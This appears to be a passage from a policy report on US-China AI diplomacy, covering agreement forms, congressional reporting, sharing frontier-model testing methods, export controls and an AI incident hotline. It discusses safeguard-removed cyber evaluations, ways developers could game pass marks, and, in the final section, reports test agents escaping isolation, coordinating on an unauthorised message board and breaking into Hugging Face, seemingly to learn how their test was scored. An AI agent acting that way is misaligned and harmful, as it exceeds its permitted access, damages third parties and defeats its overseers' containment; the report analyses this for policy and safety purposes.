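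An executive agreement must rest on the president's own constitutional powers, a statute or an earlier treaty. Renewing the Science and Technology Agreement took more than a year even though the text already existed. The United States could also leave a binding agreement. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement by executive action in 2016, and the country has since left it twice.

A treaty needs the Senate's consent, which can take years or never come. Bill Clinton signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, and the Senate rejected it in 1999. Senate approval also does little to stop a later president from withdrawing. Trump took the United States out of the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 without asking the Senate.

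The United States and China both belong to a joint committee on AI run by two standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The American member is a private institute, and the Chinese member is a government agency. Dozens of countries take part, so the meetings continue when Washington and Beijing quarrel. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend using standards bodies for ordinary product safety but not for national security. They note that the Biden administration created exemptions so that American companies could work on standards with Chinese ones, which may make legal clearance easier than for a new dialogue.

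Governments and companies use standards to gain advantages. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to base their requirements on international standards. Bucknall and colleagues describe Chinese authorities using this rule to impose telecommunications standards on foreign companies after Chinese participants had largely pushed those standards through. They consider such behaviour the exception. For frontier AI, the slow pace of standard-setting is a bigger problem. A standard often takes about three years to write, and developers may replace the models it covers several times in that period.

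| Form | Speed | Durability | Reporting to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Days or weeks, usually around a summit | Lasts while leaders keep repeating it | Only if it is significant or a senior committee member asks |
| Non-binding instrument | Weeks to months | Lasts while both sides see a use for it | The same, with an exemption for defence and intelligence |
| Executive agreement | Months to more than a year | Binding, but a president can usually withdraw | Always |
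| Treaty | Often years | Binding, though presidents have left treaties alone | Always, and the Senate must approve it first |
| International standard | About three years | Lasts until the next revision | Normally none, since the American member is private |

### Reporting agreements to Congress

The last column is based on the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which Congress passed after learning that presidents had secretly made military commitments abroad. For fifty years the act covered only binding agreements, so officials could avoid reporting a text to Congress by writing "intends" instead of "shall".

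Congress closed much of that gap in December 2022, and the new rules took effect in September 2023. Every month the Secretary of State must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees a list of the agreements that officials concluded the month before. The Secretary must also send the texts of those that took effect and explain the legal authority for each. The department then posts most unclassified texts on its website. The rules also cover a non-binding instrument if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks for it in writing.

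A written understanding with China on testing frontier models would almost certainly meet the first condition. If Treasury signed it, Treasury would have 15 days to give the State Department the text, so the department would have a part in the dialogue even while Bessent leads it. Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, could also request a particular text now, without a new law. The two fact sheets of September are a harder case, because neither government signed the other's version and a lawyer could argue that no instrument exists. If an understanding exists only in a television interview, the department has no text to send.

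The Act also has a large exemption for non-binding instruments that officials make under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The memorandum on crisis communications will probably be exempt. A memorandum on human control of military AI might be too, although that is the commitment whose exact words Congress would most want to see.

### One commitment, drafted twice

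Suppose diplomats had to write down the military understanding that Bessent announced after Shenzhen. A first draft that follows his interview closely might read:

> The two sides agree that humans must be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI must not carry out major military operations autonomously.

Almost every important word in it will cause an argument. A better draft is longer and covers less:

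> Each side intends its armed forces to use force against the other side's armed forces only after a commander has decided to do so. The commander will set the type of target, the area and the period, and will be able to call off the attack while communications last. This applies to any system that can select and attack targets by itself, whatever technology it uses. It does not apply to a system that a person has switched on to stop incoming missiles or uncrewed craft and is supervising. This text creates no rights or duties under international law.

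The second draft replaces "humans" with "a commander", because the technician who starts a machine is also a human. The vaguest word was "involved". Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. The second draft takes a middle course and lets one decision cover many strikes within limits the commander has set. Confirming every strike would be stricter, but neither military would accept that for a salvo of missiles.

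The draft replaces "military decisions" with the use of force, which leaves out supply flights and paperwork. It drops "major" because each side would call its own operations minor. It describes what a system does without naming the technology, so the negotiators can avoid both the dispute over "AI" and "super intelligence" and a debate about whether older software counts. It makes an exception for missile defence because warships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and both navies would otherwise be in breach on the day of signature.

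The second draft also protects only "the armed forces of the other side". It leaves out "territory" because China claims Taiwan as its territory, and American officials would never sign a text that seemed to agree. The omission keeps Taiwan out of the negotiation, but it also means the draft doesn't cover attacks on cities or on anyone else's forces. Some American officials would object to those gaps, with some justification.

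The text now uses "intends" instead of "agree", and its last sentence makes clear that it is non-binding. Neither government could easily tell whether the other was keeping to it. If the Pentagon signed it under its own authority, the Case-Zablocki Act would not require anyone to show it to Congress, so a mandate should require the State Department to report the text to Congress whoever signs it.

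## Exchanging testing methods without giving away capability

Bessent's remark about exchanging practices for testing models before release could mean anything from agreeing on a few definitions to sharing the questions testers use to find out whether a model can help make a nerve agent.

### What a testing practice contains

Testers start with a threat, meaning a particular kind of person trying to do a particular kind of harm. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could attack a company's network by itself. The imagined threat was an intruder who had already got into a small, poorly defended firm. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the simulated network had no defenders watching it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a success doesn't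 show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

The tasks turn the threat into something testers can score. AISI's simulation, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours.

Testers also have to decide how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities, because a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look safe. AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving as it reached that limit. Safeguards also affect test results. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May under which developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security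 testing* (2026).

A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat the task and count the successes. They also need a pass mark, and someone has to decide what happens if the model fails the test, such as stronger safeguards, release to a few customers or no release. AISI's account of Mythos Preview reports scores but no pass mark.

The United States judges models' cyber abilities against a secret threshold set up under Trump's June executive order. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to any model that reaches the threshold, before the model goes to trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and the Federation objects that no outside expert can catch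 a mistake.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished a voluntary testing framework, but it released neither the document nor its metrics (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It still hadn't published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). On cyber abilities, American negotiators would therefore be offering to exchange practices that their government keeps from its own public. Exchanging methods for chemistry and biology looks easier, because the order's classified benchmarks are about cyber.

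### Three attempts in ten, or six

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). With so few attempts, the apparent improvement could be luck.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, calculates how often luck alone would produce a gap at least this large. If the two versions were equally able, all 167,960 ways of distributing the 9 successes among the 20 attempts would be equally likely. In 62,120 of them, one version gets six or more successes and the other gets three or fewer, so *p* is about 0.37. Researchers usually want a *p* below 0.05 before they rule out luck.

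Ten attempts per version are too few to tell whether the versions were equal. The table shows the effect of more attempts, first if the results stayed in the same proportion, and then if the true success rates were 30 and 60 per cent.

| Attempts by each version | Successes in the same proportion | *p* | Chance of detecting a true rise from 30 to 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 and 6 | 0.37 | About one in eight |
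| 20 | 6 and 12 | 0.11 | About one in three |
| 30 | 9 and 18 | 0.04 | About one in two |
| 50 | 15 and 30 | 0.005 | About four in five |

About 50 attempts with each version would probably be enough. Detecting a smaller change, such as a rise from 30 to 40 per cent, with the same confidence would take about 375 attempts with each. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, charges at most $3.48 per million tokens for its V4 Pro model, so an attempt that used the whole 100 million tokens would cost no more than $348, and 50 attempts no more than $17,400. Leading American models cost more, but a government could still afford the test.

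AISI had other evidence that the later version was better, since it was the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. But suppose that American and Chinese officials had only the results from The Last Ones and had not agreed beforehand what counted as a failure. If the rule is that a model fails when it completes the attack even once, both versions fail. If a model fails when it completes the attack in at least half its attempts, the earlier version passes and the later one fails. If the later version fails only when it is clearly more capable than the earlier one, it passes. All three rules are reasonable, and an official who has already seen the results can choose the one that suits their country.

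Repeating the test until the model passes is another way to cheat. Suppose the agreed rule is that a model fails if it succeeds in five or more of ten attempts, and a model's true success rate is 60 per cent. It has about a 17 per cent chance of passing by luck. If its developer may run five series of ten and report only the best, the chance rises to about 60 per cent. The rules therefore have to fix the number of series as well as the number of attempts, and require developers to report every series.

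A result of zero successes is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all ten attempts about 35 per cent of the time. Testers need 29 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, and a patient attacker can make many more attempts than that.

The testers must also agree on which version they are testing. AISI's two results came from the same model under the same name, and Singer points out that users keep discovering new abilities after a release. A pass in March may therefore be weak evidence about the model customers use in June.

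### Choosing the tests

Conflicting evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro show how the choice of tests can determine how capable a model appears. DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as American models released some two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests. On a public mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

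CAISI sensibly chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. A Chinese developer could still object that outsiders can't rerun a private test and that the examiner works for a rival government. DeepSeek concedes part of the gap in its technical paper, which puts V4 three to six months behind the best models, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

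CAISI combines many tests into one score using a method that examiners use for students. The method assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts abilities into points, so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

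This method could be useful to two governments that won't show each other their test questions. Scores from separate private tests aren't comparable, because each scale has its own starting point. If both sides also tested the same publicly downloadable model, they could use its scores to align their scales. The comparison would be rough, and would work only if the two sets of tests measured the same kind of ability.

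### What each kind of sharing would give a rival

The table runs from the safest to the riskiest.

| What one side shares | Example | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Agreed meanings for "attempt", "success" and "safeguards off" | Almost nothing |
| Reporting templates | A form listing the threat, tokens, attempts and pass mark | Some idea of how the other side organises its testing |
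| Statistical method | Rules for how many attempts to run and how to combine scores | Better testing, and little help in building models |
| Harmless proxy tasks | A laboratory exercise with a safe microbe | Practice material for ordinary skills |
| Results | "The model completed 3 of 10 attempts" | Knowledge of which models are worth stealing or copying |
| Dangerous test items | Expert questions about making a nerve agent | Part of the recipe, and the answers to a private exam |
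| Model access | Letting the other side's testers use the model | The ability itself, at least while access lasts |

Even a harmless task can help a rival's developers if it is scored automatically, because they can train their model on it over millions of attempts and reward those that score well. Simulated networks such as The Last Ones are worse, since they would train the model to hack. The riskier half of the table begins somewhere between proxy tasks and results.

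The risk of sharing results depends on the model. CAISI has published findings about Chinese models that anyone can download, and a Chinese institute would have learned little of military value from them. Results for an unreleased American model would tell Chinese intelligence what that model could do before its customers knew. CAISI has tested such models, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. For both kinds of model, the sides should exchange counts of successful attacks but withhold the transcripts. The transcript of a successful attack shows every command the model typed, so hackers could copy the attack and developers could train another model on it.

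A second reason to keep dangerous test items secret, even among friends, is that a model that has seen the questions in training will score well without having the skill. In October, the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a test it built with CAISI that has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale withholds the data so that models will not have seen the questions before. The roughly 30 models Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly, and they usually answered even when they had recognised that a question was risky. Scale could share those findings with Chinese officials without showing them the questions.

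Access to a model is the most dangerous thing to share because it allows distillation. A developer can send a rival's model many prompts, collect the answers and train its own model to imitate them, all without the rival's weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with these companies, but its accusation explains why American companies would resist giving Chinese testers an account. An official account could have tight limits, since a genuine test needs far fewer than 16 million exchanges. But the testers would still need a version without safeguards to measure what the model can do, and a company would be reluctant to lend that version to anyone.

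A sensible first exchange would therefore use a published model, a public test and an agreed form. Moonshot's Kimi K3 would be suitable because American and British testers have already reported results for it. A Chinese institute could run the same public test with the same number of tokens and compare its results with theirs. If the results differed, the engineers could discuss that specific difference without either government giving anything away.

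### CAISI and its allies

CAISI was renamed CAISSI in 2026. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. The center must also assess "adversary SI systems", look for hidden backdoors in them, and help ensure American "dominance" of international standards. A Chinese institute invited to compare methods with the center would be working with people whose job is partly to expose the faults of Chinese products.

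CAISI's reports on Chinese models mix safety with competition. An evaluation of three DeepSeek models covered cost and adoption as well as security, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. A later one found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking censored its answers heavily in Chinese but much less in English, Spanish and Arabic. CAISI has also published findings that favoured Chinese developers, reporting in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. If a mandate sent CAISI to talk to Chinese testers, it would help to keep those talks separate from its rankings of American and Chinese models.

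CAISI also has little money for extra work. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story in El Comercio, *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. A draft House bill would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The bill would also build coalitions on AI standards that expressly exclude China, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

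CAISI and AISI already test models jointly, as an exchange with China might one day attempt. In July they tested Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights, and CAISI (2026) released the results. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, while the most capable American models did so in 6 and 7. The difference between 1 and 6 has a *p* of about 0.06, so on completions alone the gap is less certain than it looks. The average step reached is better evidence, at 17 for Kimi K3 and 28.5 for the leading American models. A public test with 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser also gave better evidence, since Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, whereas the leading models did so on 20 of the 41 on average.

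The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measured what those models could do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A reader who missed this difference could draw the wrong conclusion about which country's products are easier to misuse.

Allied testers have also found it hard to reproduce each other's results. In November 2024, AI safety institutes from several countries, not including China, formed a network in San Francisco. American, British and Singaporean testers had already jointly tested one of Meta's published models as a trial, and reported that small differences in method could change the results. Their governments were friendly, anyone could download the model, and the abilities they tested for were fairly harmless. American and Chinese testers should expect their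 first comparison to produce a disagreement, and should plan time to find its cause before anyone announces a result.

### How China tests and registers models

Since August 2023, China has required security assessments for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Providers of these services must also register with the Cyberspace Administration, which had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

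Unlike the American threshold, the Chinese pass marks are public. A national standards committee published them in February 2024, and a later national standard builds on that document. The developer must write at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 of them at random and get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. That set includes questions on China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by avoiding everything sensitive.

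These tests are statistically stronger than the 3-in-10 example. If a model gives acceptable answers to 900 of 1,000 questions, its true rate is probably within two percentage points of 90 per cent. But most of the questions concern what the model may say, and a chatbot can answer all of them acceptably and still be able to attack a network. Testing a single answer also takes far less work than testing a 20-hour attack, so a Chinese official used to samples of 1,000 might reasonably ask why American officials trust a sample of 10.

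The closest Chinese equivalent to AISI's work comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 it published tests of leading models for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, deception and self-copying. It used a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. None of the models crossed a red line, but the testers couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. These lines are the most promising thing to compare, because both sides could describe how they set them and what they do when a model crosses one without revealing their test questions.

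### Export controls and the June 2026 restriction

American export law covers information as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company may need a licence to send controlled technology abroad or to release it to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. An American engineer who showed controlled test software to a Chinese visitor at a workshop in Maryland would legally be exporting it to China.

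The regulations don't cover information that is already public. Vocabulary, templates and statistical methods could therefore go into a public document, which officials from both countries could discuss freely. Much unpublished testing knowledge would probably need no licence either. But the exporter has to judge which knowledge is controlled, and a person who wilfully breaks the law can go to prison for up to 20 years, so a cautious company lawyer will advise engineers not to take part. The Liccardo-Kiley bill is meant to remove this obstacle for approved experts.

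The law became much less predictable on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. The order followed warnings from Amazon executives and NSA reviewers about ways to bypass the models' safeguards, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

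Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two parts of the order as new. Commerce claimed power over the models themselves, whereas an earlier rule had covered only their weights. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The law firm adds that a pending bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers think it lacks that power now. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

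Commerce let some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 from 26 June, and withdrew the whole restriction four days later. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how it releases models, and to disclose malicious use. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the restriction.

If the legal theory behind the order stands, a Chinese tester who typed one question into a restricted American model would have received an export. Commerce could also bring a model under the rule overnight, by letter, during a joint test. An agreement that included access to models would need an advance licence covering the named testers and the whole test.

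The order also had no published pass mark, so four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind it and the criteria for restoring access, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, from Sam Liccardo's office. Chinese officials would want the same kind of information before they accepted an American result about a Chinese model.

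### Competition law

Once companies take part, competition law matters because the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Comparing ways to test for biological misuse is unlikely to break that law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission similarly said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. A promise among American and Chinese developers to hold back any model that failed a shared test would carry more risk, because customers could claim that their suppliers had agreed to sell less. Discussing prices or launch dates at a testing workshop would be riskier still.

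Negotiators can avoid most of this by consulting the companies only through CAISI, so that competitors never deal with each other directly. Each company would decide for itself when to release a model, unless a government ordered it to wait. If the companies still wanted a joint standard, they could first ask the Justice Department whether it would object to the plan.

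## Setting up a channel to warn of AI incidents

Better tests would not prevent every accident, so each government also needs a way to tell the other about serious ones. The two presidents endorsed an incident channel in September 2026. The Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and the American fact sheet each describe it in one sentence.

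### What is known about the channel

In New York, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). The presidents endorsed a channel days later, but Brown reported on 3 October in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) that Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. The presidents had apparently agreed to have a channel and left the rules for using it to later talks.

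Those rules were still missing in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the threshold was undefined and found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent has promised "prompt" warnings, but neither government has published a deadline or said that a warning requires a reply.

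As EconoTimes reports his description, each government would notify the other about incidents involving its own models, but the other country may find out first. Bessent told Axios that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. If he is right, an American company held evidence of a Chinese accident, and under that rule Washington would have had no duty to mention it. Whichever government learns of an incident should have to report it to the other.

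### Earlier lines between rivals

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. During the crisis, Soviet diplomats in Washington were still giving their messages to a telegraph runner, according to Lawfare. The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, since written messages are harder to misunderstand than speech and give the reader time to think. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages every hour.

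The most useful precedent for AI comes from the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it and told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over the hotline that they were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders could see American planes heading for a war zone, and the message gave them an innocent explanation before they had settled on another one.

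Since 1988, officials in Washington and Moscow have used the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to exchange routine notices, in fixed formats, about missile launches and other matters covered by treaties. Nobody has to decide whether a message merits a president's attention. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of launches. The two countries also agreed in 2013 to use the centers for cyber incidents, and American officials reportedly did so in 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the presidential election. The State Department runs the American center, so it already has a round-the-clock office for this kind of message.

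The arrangements with China look similar on paper. In January 1998 the two countries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers meet to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. Three months later they announced a secure telephone link between the presidents, and in 2008 they agreed on another between the defence ministries, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The maritime talks are a regular meeting, so they don't provide anyone to call in an emergency. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a separate working group on crisis communication has met four times.

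American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts on these lines during two crises. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot, and the American plane made an emergency landing there. American diplomats called Chinese officials for hours without getting an answer. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart. China's defence ministry refused, saying the United States had not created the proper atmosphere to talk. The two countries' defence ministers did not talk by phone or video until April 2024.

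### Whether Beijing would answer this time

The usual explanations for why China leaves crisis calls unanswered are political. A Chinese duty officer can't safely speak to Americans until the leadership has decided what happened, which may take a day or more. Chinese officials think a reliable line would make the Pentagon bolder near China's coast, and they have compared crisis lines to seat belts that encourage a reckless driver to speed. Refusing a call is also an easy way to show anger. Better equipment would not solve any of these problems.

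A hotline for AI incidents could avoid some of these problems. In 2001 and 2023, American officials called about confrontations between the two armed forces, and they wanted something from China. If they called to warn that an American company's AI agent was out of control, they would be asking for nothing, and China would be worse off if it ignored them. Either government could also blame a company, which is easier than blaming its own air force.

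Chinese officials might not send a warning about a failure of their own. China gave the United States some advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific in September 2024, but that test was planned and not embarrassing. In 2003 the Chinese authorities hid the extent of the SARS outbreak for weeks. Washington might also fail to send a warning, because it may not know about an accident at an American company.

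*Call Me Maybe*, a review of hotlines between rival states, found great uncertainty about whether they work and little empirical evidence. Leaders have rarely used hotlines in crises, and nobody can observe how those crises would have gone without one. The case for an AI channel rests mostly on its low cost and on the particular mistake it could prevent.

### The trigger and the contact point

Negotiators first need to decide which incidents require a warning. Bessent's test in September was whether an incident affected national security. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed a wider test on 7 October, 12 days after the White House announced the channel. According to MeriTalk, she wants "a secure channel with China like the Soviet era red phone" for use when a significant AI incident or a failure of control could threaten either country or international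 security. Her test could include an accident in a third country. IANS notes that her framework is a policy proposal and would need further action to become binding.

Chinese officials might want a definition that also covers political content, such as a flood of posts written by an American model. China's spy chief warned in September that AI could fuel "cognitive" warfare against the government, according to Brown. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 describes the channel as one for "major sudden incidents", a phrase from Chinese emergency law, which sorts disasters and accidents into four grades. American officials should ask whether the Chinese side intends to use those grades.

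The nuclear industry offers a better model. After the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, which Moscow acknowledged only after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout, governments agreed on a convention requiring notice of a radioactive release that could affect another state's safety. China and the United States both joined. A similar AI agreement would require notice when an AI system outside its developer's control has entered, or could enter, important systems in the other country. It would not cover propaganda or ordinary crime. A second, optional category could cover accidents elsewhere that would be useful for the other side to know about.

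"Prompt" also needs to be defined in hours. Chinese rules require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour, while a 2022 American law calls for reports within 72 hours. For the channel, a reasonable deadline would be 24 hours after a government learns of the incident, with an immediate warning if the agents are still active.

But a government can only pass on what it knows. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, argue in Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* that neither country's leading companies now supply the information the channel needs. No American federal law requires developers to report safety incidents. The accord that six companies signed at the White House commits them to find and fix problems, but sets no deadline for telling a regulator. In China, expertise and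 authority are again separate, because the institutes with many of the best technical experts cannot demand a company's internal logs. Cantwell's framework would fill the American gap by requiring developers to report dangerous cyber incidents, failed safeguards and loss of control over agents, which would probably help the channel more than the red phone itself.

The contact point should be an office staffed around the clock. In the United States, the State Department's risk reduction centre, with a CAISI engineer on call, is better suited to this than Bessent's staff. In China, the Cyberspace Administration is a better fit than the Foreign Ministry because it has authority over companies and oversees the national emergency team for computer networks. Lawfare suggests that the two governments could instead agree to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines. That would be quicker to arrange,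 but warnings would then depend on hotlines that have gone unanswered.

The rules should treat confirming receipt of a message separately from answering it. The duty officer would confirm receipt within an hour, without asking anyone's permission, and a technical answer could follow within a day. Confirming receipt would not commit a Chinese officer to any position on what happened.

### The first message and company secrets

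The first message has to help someone defend a network before anyone fully understands the incident. It should give the time of the incident, the systems known to be affected, whether the agents are still running, and how to recognise and block their traffic. It should also list what the sender doesn't know and give a time for the next message. An early message will contain mistakes, and the sender must be able to correct them without embarrassment.

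Most of the information in a useful warning is already on the victim's machines, including the agents' internet addresses, the accounts they used and the files they left behind. Company lawyers will worry about trade secrets, but the sender can leave out the model's weights, prompts, training methods and even the developer's name.

Unknown software flaws are a harder problem. If an American AI agent broke into a system through a previously undiscovered flaw, a warning would be far more useful if it described the flaw, but Chinese intelligence could then use it against everyone who hadn't fixed it. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required companies to report newly found flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and American officials suspect that Chinese state hackers read the reports. China has the same reason to distrust the NSA. A workable order is to tell the other side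 immediately how to block the attack, then tell the software's maker about the flaw, and describe the flaw over the channel once a repair is available. American officials would also need an export licence issued beforehand, so that the warning isn't delayed while they determine whether it is a controlled export.

### Test calls and blame

Hourly tests made sense for a line meant to prevent nuclear war, but an AI channel could manage with one test message a week, sent at a time the other side doesn't know in advance, and two exercises a year with an invented incident. An unanswered test would reveal a broken line before either side needed it. Tests would also make contact routine, so answering a message would no longer look like a concession. A mandate could require the State Department to tell Congress the average response time.

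The agreement also needs a sentence stating that a warning doesn't admit fault. After the 2001 collision, China demanded an apology, and the United States would not accept blame. The crew came home after 11 days, when Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" about the pilot's death and about landing without clearance. Each government could describe the letter to its own public as it liked. An AI warning can't wait 11 days for that kind of drafting. Air accident investigators follow a similar no-fault rule, working only to prevent future accidents and leaving blame to others.

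Such a sentence would bind only the two governments, so it couldn't stop a victim from suing the developer or a senator from citing the warning at a hearing. Congress could protect American developers by barring courts from using the text of a warning as evidence, while still letting victims prove the facts in other ways. China's leaders have more control over what happens to a message at home, but their officials may fear punishment for having allowed the accident, and no clause in a bilateral agreement would reassure them.

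### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face is an American company whose website hosts AI models for anyone to download. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. It also found that about 700 had joined the attack.

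The channel didn't exist in July. If it had, with a 24-hour deadline for notice, a strict trigger would have required notice when an AI system outside its developer's control entered government or critical systems in the other country, while a loose trigger would have required it when such a system broke into any outside organisation.

| Date | What happened | Strict trigger | Loose trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
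| 11–13 July | The agents broke in | Nothing due | Nothing due, because OpenAI had not traced the attack to its agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | Nothing due | Nothing due, though the US government could have passed on the news |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible | Nothing due, unless they had also reached important Chinese systems | The clock starts, if OpenAI tells the government that day |
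| 21 July | | Nothing due | Notice due |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI published their reports | Nothing due | A full explanation could follow |

Even the loose trigger would have produced a warning eight days after the attack ended and five days after the victim announced it. A shorter deadline would not have helped, because the delay came from OpenAI not knowing what its agents had done. That timing also depends on OpenAI telling Washington at once, which no federal law required. California gives developers up to 15 days to report critical safety incidents, unless there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and this attack may not have met the state's definition of such an incident. If OpenAI had taken 15 days to tell Washington, the warning to Beijing would not have been due until 5 August.

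On 21 July American officials could truthfully have written something like this:

> An American developer believes AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a US company, between 11 and 13 July. The developer says it did not intend this and has moved to contain the agents. We do not know whether they reached any system in China. Chinese developers who keep models on Hugging Face should check their accounts and files. We will write again within 72 hours.

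They should not have given a motive or the number of agents without more evidence. METR concluded weeks later that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. That is such a strange reason to attack a company that a Chinese analyst reading it in July might well have thought it was an unconvincing lie.

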